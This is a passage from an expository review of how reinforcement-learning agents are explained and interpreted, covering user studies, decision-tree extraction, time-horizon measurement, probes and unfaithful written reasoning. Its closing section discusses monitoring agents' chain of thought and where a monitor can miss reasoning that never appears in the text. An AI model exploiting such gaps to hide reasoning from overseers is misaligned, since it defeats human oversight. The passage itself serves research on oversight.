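Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested explanations on 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and predicted which of several objects it would attack at each of 14 decision points. After each prediction, they saw what the agent did. Depending on their group, they also saw saliency maps, "reward bars", both or neither.

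Reward bars split an action's Q-value by type of reward. For example, an attack's value of 40 might consist of 60 for expected damage to enemies and −20 for expected damage to friends. A different attack could have the same value without any expected damage to friends. Designers have to build this split into the agent by training a separate network for each type of reward and adding their outputs.

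At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions. People who saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). The difference between everyone who saw reward bars and everyone who did not was also significant (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086).

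The reward bars helped some participants find a fault in the agent, which expected large penalties for harming friendly units even when it was attacking enemies. All eight people who noticed this had seen the bars, which would be unlikely by chance because only about half of all participants saw them. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent changed its tactics when it was about to die, but this evidence is weaker. Of the 15 people who mentioned this change, 10 had seen the maps, and one would expect seven or eight by chance.

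Participants' success at predicting the agent's choices varied widely from one decision to the next, and Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any group improved over the 14 decisions. People can evidently learn to describe an agent's priorities without getting better at predicting what it will do.

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) also reports that people who saw maps of the objects that affected a Pac-Man agent predicted its moves about as well as people who saw plain screenshots. This fits the view of Atrey and colleagues that saliency maps are better for exploring than for explaining.

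Neither experiment showed people a sequence of actions the agent planned to take. The grandmasters did see such sequences, but they were experts learning to play better, not ordinary users trying to predict what an agent will do. An obvious next experiment would show people the map of arrows from a Sokoban network and ask them to predict the next few pushes, with a control group that sees only the board.

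How much explanation a person needs also depends on what they already believe. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) describes an agent that estimates how an observer interprets its behaviour. If the observer would misunderstand its intention, the agent can explain itself or act in a way that makes the intention clearer. For example, a robot heading for one of two neighbouring doors could turn towards its chosen door early. The agent must have an intention it can communicate, and finding that intention is the hard part for most of the networks in earlier sections.

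### Policies that people can read

Another option is to use a policy that people can read directly, such as a decision tree, a short program or a set of symbolic rules. VIPER, an algorithm from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), extracts a decision tree from a trained network. It repeats four steps:

1. Let the current policy play, and record the situations it reaches. The network plays in the first round and the latest tree in later rounds.
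2. Label each situation with the action that the network would take there.
3. Add these examples to the earlier ones, and draw a sample that favours situations where a mistake would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample.

VIPER keeps the best tree from all the rounds. Letting the tree play matters because its mistakes lead to situations the network would have avoided, and the tree has to learn what to do there.

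According to *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends VIPER to several agents, VIPER weights each situation by V(s) − min Q(s, a), the network's value for the situation minus its value for the worst action. Suppose three actions have values of 10, 9.9 and 9.8 in one situation and 10, 9 and 0 in another, and the network would take the best action in each. The weights are 0.2 and 10, so the second situation is 50 times as likely to be sampled. More of the tree's limited number of branches can then be used for situations where the choice of action makes a large difference.

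How much performance is lost depends on how small the tree has to be. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than those from DAGGER, an older imitation method, but still don't give the best possible performance for their size. A larger tree can copy the network more closely but is harder to understand. A tree with five yes-or-no questions before each action has at most 32 endpoints, while one with 15 can have 32,768. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can always trace the rules behind a deep tree's decision but could not work through the tree unaided.

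The questions also have to mean something to the reader. A test on the brightness of one pixel explains little, so designers usually give the tree a list of objects and their positions. In many recent systems, a neural network extracts that list from the image, so a person can read the decision rules but not how the network identifies the objects. Some methods that learn symbolic rules without copying a network require designers to build suitable low-level skills by hand first.

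If engineers keep the network and use the tree to explain it, the explanation will be wrong wherever the two disagree. This problem doesn't arise if they replace the network with the tree, because the tree's rules then determine what the system does. VIPER's weighting discourages disagreements that would hurt the agent's performance, but others can remain. VIPER also compares the two only in situations that arise in the ordinary game, so a tree that matches a Pong network perfectly there might still react differently when the opponent freezes.

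Replacing the network does not necessarily make an agent more brittle, as the SCoBots showed in altered Atari games. But a tree that maps the current situation directly to an action does not represent future states, so it can show which facts led to a move but not what the move prepares for. To imitate a Sokoban network, such a tree would have to reproduce the results of nine layers of computation using only questions about the current board. It would probably be too large to read or play much worse. Using a readable tree is therefore likely to reduce performance most for agents that plan.

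## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning: plans written in words

The agents in earlier sections started with random weights, but a language-model agent starts with a network already trained to predict text in an enormous collection of documents, including ones about chess, shopping websites and broken software. Reinforcement learning then adjusts this network. The observation is the text so far, and each action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. When the agent writes a command, such as one to run a program, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text.

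A common training method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which needs no value function. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the training program gives each answer i a reward r_i and calculates

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, their A values are 1, −1, −1 and 1. The program makes every token of the first and last answers more likely and every token of the other two less likely. The reward usually depends on the final answer, so nothing checks whether the words leading up to it are true.

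The other big change is that the agent can write down a plan before it acts. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the text serves as a memory, and the plan can be longer than any the network could work out in a single pass. Anyone can read the plan, but it explains the agent's behaviour only if the agent acts on it.

### Tasks that take people hours or days

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task by the time a human expert needs for it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers fit a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures. One can write such a curve as

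P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. If h is 16 hours and β is 1 (an invented value), the agent succeeds on 80% of 4-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", or two working days. It gave only a lower limit because its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker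 at tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The exact horizons are uncertain. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 16 hours could then be as short as 7 hours or as long as 37. The rate at which horizons double changed by much less, under 10% in every version of the analysis.

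Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

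Critics also doubt that these results carry over to ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI handled much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. Given METR's own results on judgement, a 16-hour horizon is best read as a claim about well-defined tasks.

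### Why a long task need not involve long foresight

A 16-hour horizon is a task length, one of the four meanings of "horizon" in the first section. It does not mean that the agent works for 16 hours or looks 16 hours ahead.

In its usual form, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit and does not discount, so the discount horizon is infinite regardless of the answer's length.

The time a person needs for a task also doesn't measure how far ahead an agent must look, as the corridor of 1,000 rooms showed. An engineer might need two days to fix a program that fails 60 tests, but an agent could fix it with little look-ahead by repairing one failure at a time and rerunning the tests after each. A chess problem that takes a person ten minutes might require far more look-ahead.

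"Depth" can be misleading too. In *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, Cui and Luo (2026) skipped layers of language models at different points in research, coding and data-processing tasks. In later turns, the models' predictions depended on more of the network's layers, including deeper ones. This measures how much computation the models use before each token, not how many future steps they consider, and that computation could grow simply because there is more text to keep track of.

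### Where long tasks break down

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in stages to find out where agents fail. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions that would complete it. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website, for example, takes eight actions. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps, such as permission checks, or by joining several tasks together. They tested agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

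In all four areas, success held steady or declined gradually as tasks got longer, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after a very small increase in length for web agents, and after a larger one for agents working with operating systems and databases.

Small errors adding up over a long task can't fully explain the pattern. If each step independently had a 98% chance of success, the agent would complete 82% of 10-step tasks, 36% of 50-step tasks and 13% of 100-step tasks. That curve is steepest at the start, whereas the agents' success fell most sharply later. Either later steps were more error-prone, or each extension of the task added more difficulty than the one before.

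To find the causes, Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the failures into seven types. Poor sub-plans were especially common, and agents also forgot earlier instructions. One agent filtered a shop's products to show only new ones but, many pages later, put a renewed one in the basket, even though the instruction to buy new was still in its input. An agent can also stop following a written plan that is still in its input.

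On a sample of 40 failures, the language model's labels agreed well with one person's (κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Two people agreed less (κ = 0.61), so the labels are partly a matter of opinion. The researchers conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but their main breakdown sorts failures by area rather than task length. The models date from 2025, and newer agents should get further before they fail.

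### Correct moves with false explanations

A written plan is causally represented, in the sense of the first section, only if changing it would change what the agent does. An agent could instead choose an action first and then write a plausible plan to fit it.

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used GRPO to train three small language models, with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to play tic-tac-toe. The game has only 5,478 legal positions, so a program can calculate the best moves in all of them. Each model read a description of a board, wrote out its reasoning and named a move. The reward gave equal weight to the format of the answer, the legality of the move and whether it was the best one.

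Training raised the share of positions in which the largest model chose a best move from 8% to 76%. The model did about as well on positions it had not trained on, so it had not simply memorised the answers. It could also play whole games after training, forfeiting none of 154, compared with 121 of 160 before. It drew all 16 of its games against a faster, cheaper version of a leading commercial model.

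Its skill did not transfer well to other ways of presenting the same board. When the researchers drew the board with text characters instead of describing it in sentences, the share of best moves fell to 50%. They also tested pairs of boards that were rotations or reflections of each other, each with a single best move. The model chose matching moves in only about 60% of these pairs, whereas a player who used the symmetry would always do so. Despite its broad knowledge from pretraining, the model failed in the same kind of way that Atari agents do when a game's colours change.

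Nagar and Tan give a few examples of written reasoning that is wrong even though the move is optimal. In one, X holds both ends of the middle row, and the model wins by taking the centre. But it justifies the move by referring to a diagonal on which O already has a square.

In another example, O is to move on this board:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | O | O | X |
| Middle | X | X | empty |
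| Bottom | empty | O | X |

The model writes that O should take the empty square in the middle row, that X will then have to block in the centre, and that O will win. But X already holds the centre, and the model also miscounts the pieces. Nagar and Tan correctly count the move as optimal, but this is not very informative. X wins on its next turn whichever of the two empty squares O takes, so either move would have counted as optimal.

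In a third trace, the model writes that only one square is empty when there are six. Its move is again optimal, but four of the six possible moves would have secured a draw. In one example of failure, the model writes that a board with four empty squares is full, then leaves open the square where X can win.

These examples show that the written reasoning can be false, sometimes absurdly so, but not how often it is. They are weaker evidence that the model reliably finds good moves by some other means, because a random move would probably have worked in two of the three successes.

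### What changed inside the tic-tac-toe model

The internal evidence is more systematic. Nagar and Tan trained linear probes to read facts about the board from the activations in a middle layer of the largest model. The table gives each probe's accuracy as an AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the probe reads | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.00 | 1.00 |
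| Stage of the game | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Patterns in rows, columns and diagonals | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Strategic situation, such as a need to block | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Training made the model a far better player, but probes could not read its strategic situation from the activations any more easily than before. In the middle layers, the stage of the game became much more prominent and whose turn it was became much less prominent, although probes could still read both perfectly. The researchers conclude that the model learned to make better use of information already in the prompt rather than to reason about strategy.

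This conclusion should be treated with caution because the probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. If the model works out threats while it writes, the information would appear later, in activations the probes didn't read. Nagar and Tan acknowledge this.

The model's results also don't fit the idea that it succeeds mainly when the prompt gives the answer away. In nearly finished positions, with at most two legal moves, it chose a best move 83% of the time, compared with 76% for random play. In open positions, with five or more legal moves, the figures were 64% and 39%. The model therefore achieved about 30% of the possible improvement over chance in the nearly finished positions and 40% in the open ones, where finding the answer should take more thought.

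To locate the decision, the researchers used activation patching, as in the Leela experiments. They took 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves. When the model was about to name its move on one board, they replaced its activations in layer 25 of 28 with those from the other board. The model then played the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the patch. Patching layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

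This shows that the choice is present shortly before the output, as it was in the next-move channels of the Sokoban network. It does not show whether the choice came from the written reasoning, from computation before the model began to write, or from both. A more direct test would alter the reasoning, for example by naming a different planned square, and check whether the move changes to match.

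### Models that act against what they encode

A model can also represent the right answer in its activations without acting on it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three language models on two tasks. In Grid, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 map and can see only the squares next to it, though the text records what it has seen. In WebShop, it searches a simulated online shop for a product that matches a description. The researchers prompted existing models and did not train them on either task.

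The agents often went in circles. The smallest model reached the goal on only 13% of the maps and repeated a pair of actions at some point on 81% of them. Luo and colleagues trained linear probes to read the value of each possible action, to find out whether the model failed to represent which move was better or failed to choose it. In Grid, an action's value depended on the shortest remaining route through the part of the map the agent had discovered. In WebShop, it was the model's average final reward over 40 continuations from that action.

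The table shows how often the probe and the model identified the better action. In the remaining cases, neither did. The last column gives the success rate in Grid and the average reward, from 0 to 1, in WebShop, before and after the intervention described below.

| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Result before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 14% → 30% |
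| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 58% → 64% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 59% → 68% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

In at least a third of the situations, the model picked a worse action even though its activations contained enough information to pick the better one. But the probes were trained on correct answers, which the models never received, so the probes may have computed part of the answer themselves. In Grid, the researchers could also read the discovered map from the activations very accurately, so a probe might estimate the best move from the map even if the network had never calculated a value. The probes did beat a simple rule that ignores obstacles. A stricter comparison would give a probe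 the map itself, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban board.

The interventions suggest the same gap between what a model encodes and what it uses that Taufeeque and colleagues found in a small Sokoban network. Pushing the activations in the direction that the probe reads had small and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues then compared the activations in pairs of similar situations, such as the same map with one square blocked or free, to learn how activations naturally change when the values of actions change. Adding this change in the later layers shifted the models' preferences more reliably.

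Finally, they used the probe to decide which action to favour and the natural change to steer the model towards it. Results improved on both tasks for all three models, though the two smaller Grid gains were only six and nine extra maps out of 100. In Grid, the researchers also replaced impossible moves with the probe's highest-rated legal move, which may account for part of the improvement. Even so, this is reasonable evidence that some bad decisions come from failing to use information the model already has. Reinforcement learning on the task itself might correct this, but the study did not test it.

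### Planning a rhyme

A model may also prepare for later text without writing down a plan. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for this in rhyming couplets. Given the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright", a model has to write a second line that ends in a rhyme, such as "night". It could choose the rhyme, or at least the sound, before it starts the second line, or it could look back at "fright" when it gets to the end.

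The researchers tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. None was trained as a game-playing agent, and the experiment involved no reinforcement learning, but it is relevant here because it tests whether language models use the information they encode about the future.

In the larger models, a linear probe could predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. On ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common words. The probe results alone would suggest that all three families plan their rhymes.

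Patching gave different results. Ma and Rui ran each model on a first line with a different ending, such as "fear", and copied the activations at the line break into the "fright" run. If the model relies on a rhyme stored there, the second line should rhyme with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, this happened in 63% of attempts when they replaced the activations at the single most effective layer. In every other model, the effect was close to zero. Replacing the activations at the last word of the first line worked well in most models, so those models were evidently attending to that word.

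In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information moved from the last word to the line break at about layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this movement to five attention heads. When they altered only what those heads carried from the last word, the rhyme changed in 57% of the second lines, nearly as many as when they replaced everything at the line break. The percentages are imprecise because they come from 20 attempts on each of five pairs of lines, but the difference between models is large.

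Even Gemma's result doesn't show a complete plan. The researchers counted any word with the new sound as a success, so the model may store only the sound and choose the word later. Like the maze agent's representation of the cheese, Gemma's representation covers where the text has to end up but not the words that lead there.

### Monitoring written reasoning

Developers can have a second model read an agent's reasoning while the agent works and flag signs of misbehavior. This is much easier than decoding activations, and it works on tasks too long for a person to follow. How much the second model can catch depends on how much of the agent's reasoning is in the text.

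One way to estimate this is to measure what a model can do without writing any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* does so for an OpenAI model released in September 2026 ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning). The model's 50% time horizon without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes, though anything from 8 minutes to an hour is possible, because the model had almost reached the top of the test suite. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated about 30 minutes using mathematics alone. The researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that such horizons would not reach 30 minutes until the end of the decade.

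These minutes and METR's hours come from different tasks, so dividing one by the other isn't valid. Still, if an agent needs to write in order to complete work that would take a person days, people should be able to read much of the reasoning behind that work. But a single decision that a person would think about for half an hour may not appear in the text at all. Finding nothing suspicious in the text is therefore better evidence about the overall course of a long project than about any single step.

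The tic-tac-toe traces also show that the reasoning a model does write can be false. A monitor can guard against this by comparing the text with other records, such as the commands the agent ran and the files it changed. In the tic-tac-toe case, a monitor that read only the model's plan for O would predict a win for O, but checking the board would show that X wins on the next move.
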